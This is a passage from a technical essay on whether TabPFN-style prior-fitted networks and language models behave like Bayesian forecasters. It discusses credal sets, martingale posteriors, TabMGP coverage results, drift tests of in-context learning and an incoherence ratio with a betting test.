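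In the work of Schervish and colleagues, the set of probabilities belongs to the gambler. In the example, it contains every distribution that gives each cause at least its posted price and divides the remaining 0.17 among the five in any way. Each ticket is worth at least its price under all of these distributions, so the gambler buys. Someone who held this set as their own opinion would refuse to sell at those prices. These sets therefore measure how far the bookie's prices are from coherence, and do not support the idea that the bookie secretly holds an imprecise opinion.

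### Does each member follow Bayes' rule?

A credal set is updated on new data by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately. The sets of Caprio and colleagues follow this rule by construction, apart from the error of the variational approximation, but we have to check whether a hidden set does.

Suppose two copies of a network both forecast a 0.50 chance of heads before any flips, and then 0.60 and 0.72 after a head. If each copy represents a prior, the first must forecast 0.40 after a tail and the second 0.28. A copy that gives any other value does not represent a prior, however reasonable the range from 0.60 to 0.72 looks. Reason and colleagues found incoherent forecasts from TabPFN, and a network cannot represent a prior wherever its own forecasts are incoherent. They tested the network as a whole. Nobody appears to have checked whether the answers from different orders or routes within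 one network can be sorted into priors that each update correctly.

Each forecast can match some prior even if no single prior matches them all. A well-known rule for estimating a coin's bias, designed to minimize the worst-case squared error, gives (h + √n/2)/(n + √n) after h heads in n flips. For each n it is the exact Bayesian answer under some prior, but as Schervish and colleagues point out, the prior must change with n. Used as a forecast, the rule gives heads a probability of 0.75 after one flip that lands heads. Its expected forecast after another flip is 0.75 × 0.793 + 0.25 × 0.50, or about 0.72, whereas under a single prior it would stay at 0.75.

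They find the same pattern in hypothesis tests with a fixed error rate. One example is a test, at the usual 5% level, of whether a true value is 0 or 1. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, a Bayesian who gave the value 0 a prior probability of 0.76 would use the same test. With a standard deviation of 2, that probability is 0.67. A statistician who always tests at 5% is exposed to a sure loss of up to 0.083 per unit set aside.

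Both examples involve several priors, but the rule switches from one to another as the sample changes. A forecaster with a credal set keeps all the priors at once and reports the range of their forecasts. A PFN whose forecasts resemble those of one prior for small tables and another for large ones would be switching, which leads to sure loss.

### Does the width respond to evidence?

If the width of a set represents epistemic uncertainty, it should eventually shrink as evidence accumulates. For the set containing the uniform prior and the prior 6θ(1 − θ), the two forecasts are 0.067 apart after one head but only 0.006 apart after 80 heads in 100 flips. The width need not fall at every step. Before any flips, both priors forecast 0.50, so the width is zero, but after two heads it is 0.083. The width at a single small sample size is therefore a poor guide to ignorance, and a fair test has to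 track it over many observations.

The width should also stay the same if only the wording of a prompt or the training seed changes. A defender could reply that disagreement between seeds is epistemic, because Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty about how well the trained model approximates the best available one as epistemic. This makes sense for an ordinary classifier, because its training data are the evidence and more data reduce the disagreement. But a PFN is trained on simulations, which carry no information about the user's table, and here the table is the evidence. When Hülskamp and colleagues increased the number of simulated datasets, their copies disagreed less on real tables, although the users of those tables would have learned nothing new.

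The width across orders also fits this view poorly where researchers have manipulated it. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position count within each example, most of the variance due to order disappeared, although the evidence in the prompt was the same. This is the opposite of what the view predicts, but the result comes from one task and one model, and variation due to wording may behave differently.

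Most experiments with credal widths use designed sets and test whether the width is useful. Both Chau and colleagues and Wang and Chau use selective classification, in which the classifier abstains on the cases with the widest sets and the researchers check whether it is more accurate on the rest. In Manchingal's experiments, the sets were narrow for images like those in training and varied more for images from other collections. Good results on such tests show that the width gives a useful warning, but they cannot show that it represents an imprecise opinion, because ordinary approximation error would often pass the same tests. For example, the errors that Hülskamp and colleagues measured were concentrated near the boundary between "yes" and "no", where misclassifications are also most likely.

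### Do choices show indecision?

An imprecise opinion should also affect behaviour. Someone whose probabilities for heads run from 0.50 to 0.53 should neither buy nor sell the ticket at 0.515, or should hedge between the two. The abstaining classifiers do something like this, but only because their designers added a rule for abstaining when the set is wide.

A PFN only outputs a distribution, so any hedging would come from a decision rule that the user attaches, and this test cannot reveal a set of priors inside the PFN. Language models can be tested more directly. A researcher could ask a model, in separate conversations and many wordings, for the most it would pay for a ticket and the least it would accept for one. A gap between the two prices would favour the view if it narrowed as the prompt listed more flips and stayed the same across wordings. The gap alone would not be enough, since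 the model may only be imitating how people bargain.

### One sharp number per query

The simplest objection to this view is that a network never outputs a range. For the first flip, the coin network outputs 0.50, with no sign that 0.53 was also a candidate. Its training loss cannot score an interval.

Defenders can reply that the set belongs to the whole procedure of querying with the examples in different orders, by different routes and on different copies of the network. A single query then samples one answer from the set, much as a person with a vague opinion will name one number when pressed. This reply is consistent, but it makes the set depend on what the procedure includes. Orders have a natural limit, because a list of examples has a finite number of them, and the range of answers over all of them is a definite property of the network. But an order-blind PFN gives the same answer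 for every order, so only different routes and copies can reveal a set.

The number of copies has no natural limit, and the range of their forecasts widens as more are trained. If the forecasts vary like draws from a normal distribution, the expected distance between the highest and the lowest is about 1.1 standard deviations for two copies, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. Training more copies would therefore make the supposed opinion less precise even if the evidence and the network in use stayed the same. Reporting a fixed share of the copies, say the middle 90%, would stop the growth, but the analyst would have to choose the share. A user who runs the network once and acts on 0.50 also trades exactly like a forecaster with a single probability, because the other answers can influence a decision only if somebody collects them.

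## Third view: a prediction rule that needs no prior

On the third view, a network is a rule that turns data into forecasts, and asking for its prior is a mistake. Users should judge it by how good its forecasts are, as they would any other statistical method. Nagler took this position when he described PFNs as ordinary prediction methods tuned in advance on simulated tasks. On this view, the outputs 0.50, 0.70 and 0.36 are just three forecasts, each of which may score well or badly.

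Log loss on fresh data is enough to judge forecasts of the next observation. But many users want to estimate a quantity such as a coin's long-run share of heads or the effect of floor area on house prices, and to know how uncertain the estimate is. A Bayesian gets this uncertainty from the posterior, which requires a prior. Predictive Bayesian inference derives it from the forecasts alone, an approach that Fortini and Petrone call "Bayesian learning without the prior".

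### Uncertainty as missing data

Anyone who had seen the whole endless sequence of flips could compute the share of heads exactly. For Fong, Holmes and Walker (2022), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, uncertainty therefore exists only because observations are missing, and a prediction rule can fill them in:

1. Draw the next observation from the rule's forecast, given the real data.
2. Add it to the data, update the forecast, draw another observation, and continue for a long time.
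3. Compute the quantity of interest on the completed dataset.
4. Return to the real data and repeat the whole simulation many times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty.

Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten flips, and the rule is the uniform prior's formula, which gives heads a probability of (1 + h)/(2 + n) after h heads in n flips. The first simulated flip lands heads with probability 8/12. The next lands heads with probability 9/13 after a head and 8/13 after a tail. After thousands of flips, the share of heads settles at a value that differs from run to run. About 95% of these values lie between 0.39 and 0.89, which is also the 95% range of the exact posterior.

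The agreement follows from a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. If the forecasts come from a prior and Bayes' rule, the posterior average of θ converges to the θ that generated the data. Simulating the future and computing the average therefore gives the same distribution as drawing θ from the posterior. Fong and colleagues demonstrated this with ten measurements from a normal distribution of unknown mean. The posterior average started at 1.84 in every run. After 1,000 simulated measurements, it had settled at different values in different runs, and the distribution of these values nearly matched the exact posterior.

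Fong and colleagues keep the procedure but allow prediction rules that don't come from a prior, and call the resulting distribution a martingale posterior. The simplest such rule, known as the Bayesian bootstrap, draws each new observation at random from all those so far, real and simulated. (The ordinary bootstrap draws only from the real data.) For a coin, the predicted probability of heads is the share of heads so far. After ten heads in ten flips, every simulated flip is a head and the martingale posterior has zero spread. So if the rule is overconfident, the martingale posterior is too.

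### What the martingale property buys

The procedure works only if the simulated forecasts converge. The martingale property guarantees that they do, and a trading argument shows why. If the forecast is the price of a ticket on heads, a trader can buy a ticket whenever the price falls below 0.40 and sell it when the price rises above 0.60. Under the martingale property, price changes average zero, so the trader's expected profit is zero. Each completed round earns at least 0.20, and an unfinished last round can lose at most 0.40. The expected number of completed rounds is therefore at most two, so the forecast cannot swing between 0.40 and 0.60 for ever. The same is true of any other pair of levels, so the forecast converges. The limit is random because it depends on the simulated flips.

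The martingale property also makes the average of the limits equal to the current forecast, so the simulation adds uncertainty without shifting the estimate. Fong and colleagues require both convergence and this unchanged average for a valid martingale posterior. Their approach gives up exchangeability and the usual coherence of belief updating.

Something like a prior still appears late in the sequence. Once the forecast has almost settled at some value p, the following flips are nearly independent, each with probability p of heads, so their order hardly matters. The value of p varies between runs, and its distribution across runs that start without data acts as a prior. Fortini and Petrone point out that this requires only that the forecasts converge, with or without the martingale property. But the early forecasts need not follow from that prior, as the one-fifth coin rule shows.

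Polson and Zantedeschi object that the martingale property fixes only the average of the limit. Suppose machine components have an average failure probability of 0.1. If the probability is known to be exactly 0.1, four components all fail with probability 0.0001. If it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the average is the same, but the probability that all four fail rises to about 0.00065. The objection applies to an analyst who states only a current forecast and promises that later forecasts will average out to it, but not to a complete prediction rule, which determines the whole distribution of the limit.

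The width of that distribution depends on how fast the rule learns. Let Δₘ be the change in the forecast after the m-th observation. Fortini and Petrone show that, under conditions that include the martingale property, after many observations the limit is roughly normal around the current forecast, with variance V/n, where V is the average of (mΔₘ)² over the data so far. For the uniform prior's coin formula, V is close to p(1 − p), which gives the usual variance of a sample proportion. Halving every step would halve the standard deviation. A rule that always forecasts 0.50 converges at once and leaves no uncertainty. The spread therefore measures how far the rule's forecasts are still likely to move, and it matches the real uncertainty only if the rule learns at a suitable speed.

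### A weaker condition

Trained networks rarely satisfy the martingale property exactly, so *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition from Battiston and Cappello, under which a sequence is "almost conditionally identically distributed". After each observation, the current forecast may differ from the average forecast after one more observation. The martingale property requires this gap, measured in total variation distance, to be zero every time, whereas the weaker condition requires only that the gaps along an infinite sequence have a finite sum. The forecasts still converge and the sequence is exchangeable in the limit, but the average limiting forecast can differ from the current one by up to the expected sum of the gaps.

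Even small gaps fail the condition if they shrink too slowly. Suppose a rule forecasts the share of heads so far plus 0.01, up to a maximum of 1. After n flips, the next simulated flip raises the share by 0.01/(n + 1) on average. This gap is only 0.00001 after 1,000 flips, but the sum of the gaps grows without limit, so the rule fails. If the rule added 0.1/√n instead, the added amount would also be 0.01 after 100 flips, but the gaps from then on would add up to only about 0.01. A network can therefore meet the condition if its error shrinks quickly enough as data accumulate, but not if it has a small constant bias.

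### Keeping only TabPFN's first forecast

TabPFN seems well suited to this procedure because it needs no retraining when a simulated row is added to the table. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) tested whether it has the martingale property. They gave it 25 values from a skewed distribution, drew a new value from its forecast, added it to the data, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. If the property held, the average forecast would have stayed the same. Instead, it first widened and later became clearly skewed towards high values.

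Nagler and Rügamer conclude that using TabPFN in this way gives "meaningless results". They keep only its first forecast, made from the real data, and use a different rule after that. After each simulated value, this rule mixes the old forecast with a version of it concentrated around that value. A formula called a Gaussian copula produces the concentrated version. Averaged over all the values the simulation could have drawn, the concentrated version equals the old forecast, so the martingale property holds exactly. With 25 real values, the weight on the concentrated version falls from about 7% at the first step to 0.9% at the 200th.

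The update also takes much less computation than running a transformer on a growing table. Nagler and Rügamer prove that its forecasts converge, and they recommend 200 steps. Their theoretical bound is too loose to justify that number. With 225 real and simulated values in total, the upper bound on the probability of a further change of 0.1 or more is 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The recommendation therefore depends on their experiments, where the forecasts stabilized within 200 steps.

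They also tested 90% intervals for various quantiles on simulated datasets of 100 rows, with only 20 datasets per case. Coverage, the share of datasets in which an interval contains the true value, ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 and was lowest at inputs where the outcome hardly varied.

This method gives up much of what TabPFN could contribute. TabPFN supplies the centre of the distribution, but the copula determines its spread through a smoothing parameter. Nagler and Rügamer tune this parameter on 1,000 values simulated from the first forecast. They acknowledge that the update cannot correct a serious bias in that forecast. If the forecast gives heads a probability of 0.70 when the exact answer is 2/3, the simulated futures will also average 0.70.

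### TabMGP: keeping the whole rule

Ng and colleagues take the opposite course and let TabPFN make every forecast. They argue that the martingale property is sufficient for a usable result but not necessary. Their method, TabMGP, works as follows:

1. Start from the real table and pick the inputs of one existing row at random as the inputs of a new row.
2. Give the table and these inputs to TabPFN, and draw the new row's outcome from its forecast.
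3. Add the new row to the table and return to step 1, normally until the table has 500 simulated rows.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the completed table and record its coefficients.
5. Repeat everything from the real table to obtain 100 sets of coefficients.

TabPFN doesn't predict inputs, so step 1 uses the Bayesian bootstrap. The coefficients are the values that would fit best if the user had all the data, and they don't have to be parameters of the process that generated the table. Ng and colleagues prefer TabPFN to a language model because its predictions don't depend on row order and it is trained to approximate a Bayesian answer.

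They also checked the weaker condition. They gave TabPFN 100 rows with two inputs and a yes/no outcome, then simulated outcomes up to 1,100 rows, with the inputs of all later rows fixed at a single value. They did this for ten input values, measuring the gap at every twentieth row. The running total of the gaps did not level off, which suggests that TabPFN fails the weaker condition too.

Ng and colleagues caution that beyond about 1,000 rows, any real gap is smaller than the network's numerical precision. Rounding errors don't shrink as the table grows, and they add a similar amount to each measured gap, so the total would keep rising even for a rule that met the condition exactly. Also, no finite number of gaps can show whether an infinite sum converges.

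Ng and colleagues rely on practical checks instead of a proof. The main check tracks the average distance between the coefficients fitted to the real table and those fitted to the growing one. This distance should flatten out at a value above zero. It usually did within 500 steps, though some problems needed 1,000. When they repeated the check on 20 datasets per problem, a few paths jumped or diverged, typically because the real rows were too similar. In one regression problem, they also confirmed that the spread narrowed around the true coefficients as the number of real rows increased.

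### Coverage results

The coverage tests used 11 synthetic problems and 19 based on real tables, with 100 datasets for each. Most datasets had 20 to 100 rows. For a real table, Ng and colleagues treated the coefficients fitted to the whole table as the truth and gave the methods small samples from it. Each method had to produce a region that contains all the true coefficients at once with probability 0.95. With 100 datasets, chance alone moves measured coverage by about 0.02.

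The table compares TabMGP with the Bayesian bootstrap, ordinary Bayesian regression under a wide prior, and a version of Nagler and Rügamer's copula method that Ng and colleagues adapted to these problems.

| Problems | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Bayes, wide prior | Copula started from TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, numerical outcome (7) | 0.99–1.00 | 0.46–0.66 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
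| Real, numerical outcome (9) | 0.90–1.00 | 0.66–0.95 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.17–1.00 |
| Synthetic, yes/no outcome (4) | 0.78–0.91 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real, classes as outcome (10) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.68–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 1.00 (8 problems) |

TabMGP's coverage reached 0.95 or more in 22 of the 30 problems, including 15 of the 19 real ones. It did far better than the Bayesian bootstrap on numerical outcomes, so TabPFN's forecasts help there, but they did not improve coverage on the synthetic yes/no problems.

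Ng and colleagues report that TabMGP's coverage is too low in classification problems with few rows per coefficient. Stopping the simulation early may explain part of this. Starting from 100 rows, simulating 500 more captures only five sixths of the variance that an endless simulation would. With 11 coefficients, as in the synthetic yes/no problems, the missing variance alone would lower an ideal rule's joint coverage from 0.95 to about 0.87.

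The Bayesian method with a wide prior met the coverage target in every problem, but its regions were larger. The total variance of its coefficients was higher than TabMGP's in 29 problems and equal in one. The main comparison in the paper uses another Bayesian baseline, whose coverage was only 0.33 and 0.09 on the two tables with more than two classes. That baseline centres its prior on an estimate from the same data it then uses for updating. Using the data twice roughly halves the variance and makes the regions too small. TabMGP therefore improves on ordinary Bayesian regression in the size of its regions rather than in coverage.

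Restoring the martingale property did not reliably help. On a table about building heating, the copula method started from TabPFN covered the truth in only 17% of datasets, compared with 100% for TabMGP. On yes/no outcomes, the copula method always covered the truth, but its variance was up to 16 times TabMGP's. These results support the claim that the martingale property is not what makes such a method accurate, though the copula method was designed to forecast outcomes at given inputs rather than to estimate regression coefficients.

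### Drift that the checks can miss

If the simulated futures drift, they may have no limit, or they may have one that reflects the drift more than the data. This can be hard to notice. Suppose a user has flipped a fair coin 100 times and simulates 500 more flips with the rule that adds 0.01 to the share of heads. The average share of heads rises by only 0.018. A 95% interval from these simulations would contain the true bias in about 91% of datasets, compared with 93% without the added 0.01. The distance that Ng and colleagues track would be about 0.039 after 500 simulated flips and 0.043 after 1,000, compared with 0.036 and 0.038 for the rule without drift. A user would probably accept both curves as flat.

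Yet if the simulation runs forever, this rule always converges to a coin that only lands heads, whatever the real data were. It would take roughly 2 × 10²³ flips for the average share of heads to get close to 1. The rule can therefore have good coverage at 500 steps and still have a worthless limit, and a martingale posterior is defined as the distribution of the limit.

Ng and colleagues advise users to run longer simulations if the curve has not flattened and to distrust results from unstable paths. They see their findings as evidence that the existing theory is too strict. The coin example suggests instead that the method works because it stops before the drift matters. The version of TabPFN they used could not supply an infinite sequence anyway, since it accepts at most about 10,000 rows.

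Fong and colleagues remark that if the population is finite, a simulation that stops at the population's size gives the uncertainty about it directly, without taking a limit. A user of TabMGP could likewise ask what the coefficients would be after 500 more rows. Drift then matters only as far as it accumulates over those rows, and the user can check the answer if the rows are ever collected.

### Coverage without belief

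Coverage cannot support Ng and colleagues' description of the limit of the simulations as a latent Bayesian model that the prediction rule has internalized. They also tested a standard large-sample formula, which places a normal distribution around the fitted coefficients. Its coverage reached 0.95 in 27 of the 30 problems, more problems than TabMGP's did, though its regions were usually larger. Nobody would conclude from this that the formula has beliefs about the coefficients. Coverage is a property of a method over many datasets, and a method can achieve it by producing wide enough regions.

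A defender of the third view can drop latent models, because the view doesn't depend on beliefs, but must still decide which of the network's outputs make up the rule. If the rule consists of the coin network's next-step forecasts, chaining them gives the second flip a 0.53 chance of heads. The network's direct answer of 0.50 is then not part of the rule, so it doesn't conflict with it.

A table has no such natural chain, since its rows can arrive in any order. In the lender's example, the probability that both applicants default depended on whose result came first. TabMGP picks the inputs of future rows at random, so its results mix many orders. This mixing may be harmless for a regression coefficient, but a lender who needs the probability of a joint default has to choose one order and has no basis in the forecasts for preferring either.

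## Whether the errors are random or systematic

If a network's predictions match those of a single prior except for random noise, its errors should have no consistent direction and should shrink as the approximation improves. These two properties need separate tests, because errors can have a consistent direction and still shrink.

Researchers can test whether the errors tend to go in one direction by having the network simulate many continuations of its data, as for a martingale posterior, and averaging its forecasts at each step across the continuations. For example, a network that has seen 50 coin flips might forecast with the uniform prior's formula plus an error of about 0.01.

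- If the errors point in random directions, they largely cancel in this average. Only the error of the first forecast remains, because every continuation starts from it. The average may therefore shift by about 0.01 over the first few simulated flips, but then stays nearly level.
- If every forecast is 0.01 too high, the simulated flips contain slightly too many heads, and the later forecasts treat these as evidence. The average rises by 0.011 over 100 simulated flips and by 0.030 over 1,000.

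A hidden set of priors would not produce a lasting drift either, because the average forecast stays constant under each prior in the set. A prediction rule without a prior may drift, but users can derive uncertainty from its simulated futures only if the drift disappears quickly.

### Language models that continue a sequence

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran such simulations on six language models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. The models are now several generations old, but later tests build on the design. Each prompt stated that the data were independent draws from one source. There were three kinds of data:

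- **Coin flips**, written as ones and zeros, with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Gaussian values**, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- **Clinical text**, which listed for each patient whether they had a fever and whether they had a certain disease. The probability of disease was 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without.

For the coin and Gaussian data, the prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations. The model generated 200 continuations per setting, each half or twice as long as the list in the prompt. Falck and colleagues computed two statistics from them. The first is the difference between the averages of the first and second halves of the continuations. The second tests whether a simulated outcome is as strongly related to the next outcome as to later ones, which the martingale property requires. A model that often repeats its last answer would fail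 this test.

They simulated 300 sets of continuations from an exact Bayesian model to see how much these statistics vary by chance, and took the range containing 95% of the results. The choice of prior hardly affects this range. For the coin, replacing the uniform prior with one centred on a bias of 1/12 changed the bounds by about 0.0001.

Falck and colleagues did not expect a language model to follow Bayes' rule exactly. A general-purpose model has to recognize that its task is to continue a list of independent flips, and at any step it may do something else. If it has a 1% chance of lapsing at each step, 22% of 25-flip continuations will contain at least one lapse, compared with 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the continuations short and discarded those with extreme averages.

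They also worked out how large a violation would have to be to matter. After 25 heads in 50 flips, the coin's bias has a variance of about 0.0047 under the uniform prior. The probability of two heads includes this variance, so an error of 0.005 in that probability could make the variance appear to vanish or double. An error is harmless only if it is well below 1/n for n observations. Their plots mark a margin of 0.1/n, which is 0.002 for 50 flips.

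On short coin continuations, most models stayed within the bounds. With 50 observed flips, the main exception was GPT-4, which failed for biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Models violated the bounds more often when the continuation was twice as long as the data. In the longest test, only the open models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B continued a list of 100 flips with 1,000 more, and the share of ones kept rising.

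The Gaussian results were worse. With a mean of −1, 100 observed values and 50 simulated ones, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's simulated values, however, had a variance of only 0.71. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and uncertainty about the mean can only increase the variance of a Bayesian forecast, so this result rules out the model described in the prompt. It does not rule out a prior that treats the variance as unknown. On the clinical text, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the martingale property.

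### What short continuations can detect

The good results on short coin continuations are weak evidence that the errors are random, because short continuations cannot reveal a small drift. The table assumes a fair coin, 200 continuations and forecasts that are always 0.01 too high. It compares the rise this would cause between the first and second halves of the continuation with the smallest rise that would fall outside the 95% bounds.

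| Observed flips | Simulated flips | Rise caused by the error | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.002 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.004 |

A model with this constant error would usually pass both shorter tests and fail the longest, so the longest test is the most informative about small systematic errors. In that test, the drift had a fixed direction. A prior that favours ones cannot explain the drift, because under any prior the expected share of ones is the same at every step of the continuation. Occasional lapses could explain it only if they produced ones too often, which would also be a systematic error. For these two models, the result is evidence against a single prior plus random noise.

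A fine-tuning experiment gave some support to the prediction that errors shrink as the approximation improves. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, did badly on the coin-flip task. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 sequences of flips whose biases came from the uniform prior, which is close to how a PFN learns. Its continuations then came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the checks.

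Training for other purposes may have the opposite effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally had the worst results, and they were the only models in the study trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning). GPT-3.5 also had the wrong amount of uncertainty, because the estimates of the coin's bias from its continuations varied too little when the prompt contained few flips, and this spread shrank too slowly as flips were added. A strong prior centred near the true bias could explain the narrow spread at the start, but it would also keep the spread narrow later.

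### Drift that settles

For their 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues ran a test of the same kind on a PFN. They simulated continuations for 100 datasets drawn from the prior and tracked the average standard deviation of the forecasts. It fell slightly over the first few steps and then settled. They describe the early narrowing as a violation of the martingale property but stress that the experiment was very small.

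Narrowing alone does not prove a violation, because a Bayesian forecaster's individual forecasts also narrow as data arrive. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 and an unknown mean with a very wide prior. After four observations, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.12, which falls towards 1 as simulated values accumulate. Only the average of the forecasts over all continuations has to keep its original width, since it includes the scatter of their centres. If Müller and colleagues plotted the standard deviations of individual forecasts, the narrowing could be ordinary learning. The drift that Nagler and Rügamer found in TabPFN is easier to interpret because they tracked the averaged forecast. However, they started from a single dataset.

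Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Since each answer is a single letter, they could read the probability of every option directly from the model. On a commonsense question, the probabilities averaged over many runs shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off.

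A random error in the first forecast would produce an early shift followed by a plateau, but a constant error can look similar. Suppose a coin forecaster starts without data and always forecasts 0.01 more than the uniform prior's formula gives. Its average forecast rises by 0.011 over the first five simulated flips, but by only 0.001 from the 46th to the 50th. Apparent stability after a few steps therefore doesn't rule out a slow drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it.

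Two methods reduced the drift. The first adds seed answers to the prompt, which are answers the model gave independently when asked the question in the ordinary way. Five seed answers removed most of the early shift. The second is fine-tuning with a self-consistency loss, which trains the model's forecasts for earlier answers to match its average forecast for an answer up to six steps ahead. That average is treated as a fixed target.

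Kim and colleagues tested both methods on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with 50 questions from three benchmarks. Fine-tuning reduced the drift more than seed answers did, and combining the two reduced it most. Their measure adds up absolute differences in probability, so it shows the size of the drift but not whether it goes in the same direction across questions, for example towards the first option.

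The accuracy results show what the forecasts converge to. The untuned model was scored on how often each option appeared across its repeated answers, while scoring the fine-tuned model required only its first forecast.

| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy in % | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked once | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
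| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent true belief, which it reaches only after several answers. The second row makes this doubtful, because repeated answers without seeds were much less accurate than a single direct answer. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the instruction to answer repeatedly, which included an example string of letters. Repeated forecasts can also stabilize without getting more accurate.

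Less drift did not always come with a better log loss, either. With five seed answers, fine-tuning lowered the log loss on CommonsenseQA from 0.88 to 0.79, but raised it from 1.07 to 1.27 on TinyMMLU and from 0.76 to 1.28 on AI2-ARC. All of these values were still far lower than the 2.4 to 5.5 for a question asked once.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Falck and colleagues tested a 2026 frontier language model, so their results do not show whether such models would drift less. In the older experiments, GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model, so drift does not necessarily shrink as models become more capable.

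### The incoherence ratio

The size of a drift is hard to compare across models, because some models change their forecasts much more than others when new data arrive. Reason and colleagues therefore measure the average shift relative to how much the shifts vary. For a given table and target, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw one or more new observations from the model's own forecasts.
2. Update the model on them and record how far its forecast for the target shifts.
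3. Return to the original table and repeat.
4. Divide the square of the average shift by the variance of the shifts.

The incoherence ratio is the square of the average shift divided by the variance of the shifts. It is zero for a coherent model, whose shifts average zero. For the network that forecasts 0.50 before any flips, 0.70 after a head and 0.36 after a tail, the shifts are +0.20 and −0.14, each with probability 0.50. The average shift is 0.03. Each shift differs from this average by 0.17, so the variance is 0.0289 and the ratio is 0.0009/0.0289, or 0.031.

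A second network that responds less to each flip might forecast 0.60 after a head and 0.46 after a tail. Its average shift is also 0.03, so the two networks are equally incoherent by total variation distance. But the variance of its shifts is only 0.0049, which gives a ratio of 0.18. A high ratio can therefore result from a large average shift or from a weak response to data. A model whose forecast shifts by the same amount whatever it observes has an infinite ratio.

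Reason and colleagues call the average shift the systematic part of an update, but this only means that it remains after averaging over imagined observations at one history. Random errors also produce an average shift, because the error in the current forecast is the same in every repetition. The ratio squares the shift, which removes its sign. A network whose forecasts shift upwards for half of its targets and downwards for the other half can therefore have the same ratio as one whose forecasts always shift upwards. The ratio can be used to test whether errors shrink, but not whether they share a direction.

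### Betting against coherence

An estimated ratio is rarely exactly zero, even for a coherent model, so Reason and colleagues added a significance test based on betting. A gambler starts with one unit and bets in each round that the next shift will point in the same direction as the average of the shifts so far. If the model is coherent, the shifts have no average direction, and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%, so researchers can check after every round and reject coherence as soon as the money reaches that amount. This test needs no reference Bayesian model, unlike the test of Falck and colleagues.

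The test needs many rounds when the shifts are small. To prevent unusual models from causing false alarms, it caps each stake at half the gambler's money and scales each payoff by the largest shift any two forecasts could produce. Against the coin network above, even a gambler who knew the right direction from the start and always staked the maximum would need about 340 rounds. If the test fails to reject coherence after a limited number of rounds, that is weak evidence that the model is coherent.

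### Refining an approximation

Reason and colleagues tested whether incoherence shrinks as an approximation improves, using a Gaussian process, whose exact predictions are available. A sparse Gaussian process approximates it by summarizing the data with a limited set of representative inputs, called inducing points, and more points give a finer approximation. The experiment covered 200 tasks. In each, the model received 24 observations, then eight more as an update, and made forecasts at 64 inputs.

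They compared two ways of updating, one that keeps the original inducing points and one that selects new ones from the enlarged dataset. Both start from identical forecasts. The table shows the incoherence ratio for each, next to the KL divergence between the exact and approximate forecasts before the update.

| Inducing points | KL divergence before update (nats) | Ratio, points kept | Ratio, points reselected |
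|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.124 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 0.0045 | 0.040 | 0.153 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.016 | 0.0022 |
| 24 | below 0.000000001 | 0.012 | 0.000005 |

In both columns the ratio falls as the number of inducing points grows, as expected if the method has a single prior and some approximation error. But with the original points it levels off at 0.012, even though the forecasts before the update are practically exact. The errors arise during the update, because the old points cannot represent the new data well and because the update ignores the variance that the points leave unexplained, which the forecasts include. The error is therefore systematic rather than independent noise. But the method still approximates a definite target, the exact Gaussian process, and reselecting the points nearly eliminates the incoherence, so a systematic error does not rule out a single underlying prior.

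The same experiment included a transformer trained on data simulated from this Gaussian process, so it is similar to a PFN. Its ratio was 0.013, meaning that only about 1% of the average squared shift was systematic in the sense of Reason and colleagues. The betting test still rejected coherence in 99% of tasks, compared with 40% for the sparse approximation with 22 fixed points, which had the same ratio. The speed of the test depends mainly on the absolute size of the average shift. After the update, the transformer was closer to the exact forecast than any sparse approximation with fixed points.

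Incoherence also occurs in networks whose designers state a prior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* (Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, 2025) found that approximate Bayesian neural networks update incoherently. Pituk and colleagues updated models on imagined data, as Reason and colleagues did, but compared the models' scores on test data instead of their full forecasts. The designers of such networks choose the prior themselves, so a target prior exists, and the incoherent updates show that the approximation fails to follow it.

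### TabPFN on real tables

Reason and colleagues also measured the ratio on eight real datasets, three with numerical outcomes and five with categorical ones. Each update added a quarter as many rows as the training table contained, with outcomes drawn from the model's own forecasts. Most models ran on ten random splits of each dataset, for 500 rounds per split. TabPFN takes a lot of compute to run, so it ran on only one split of each dataset, for 128 rounds.

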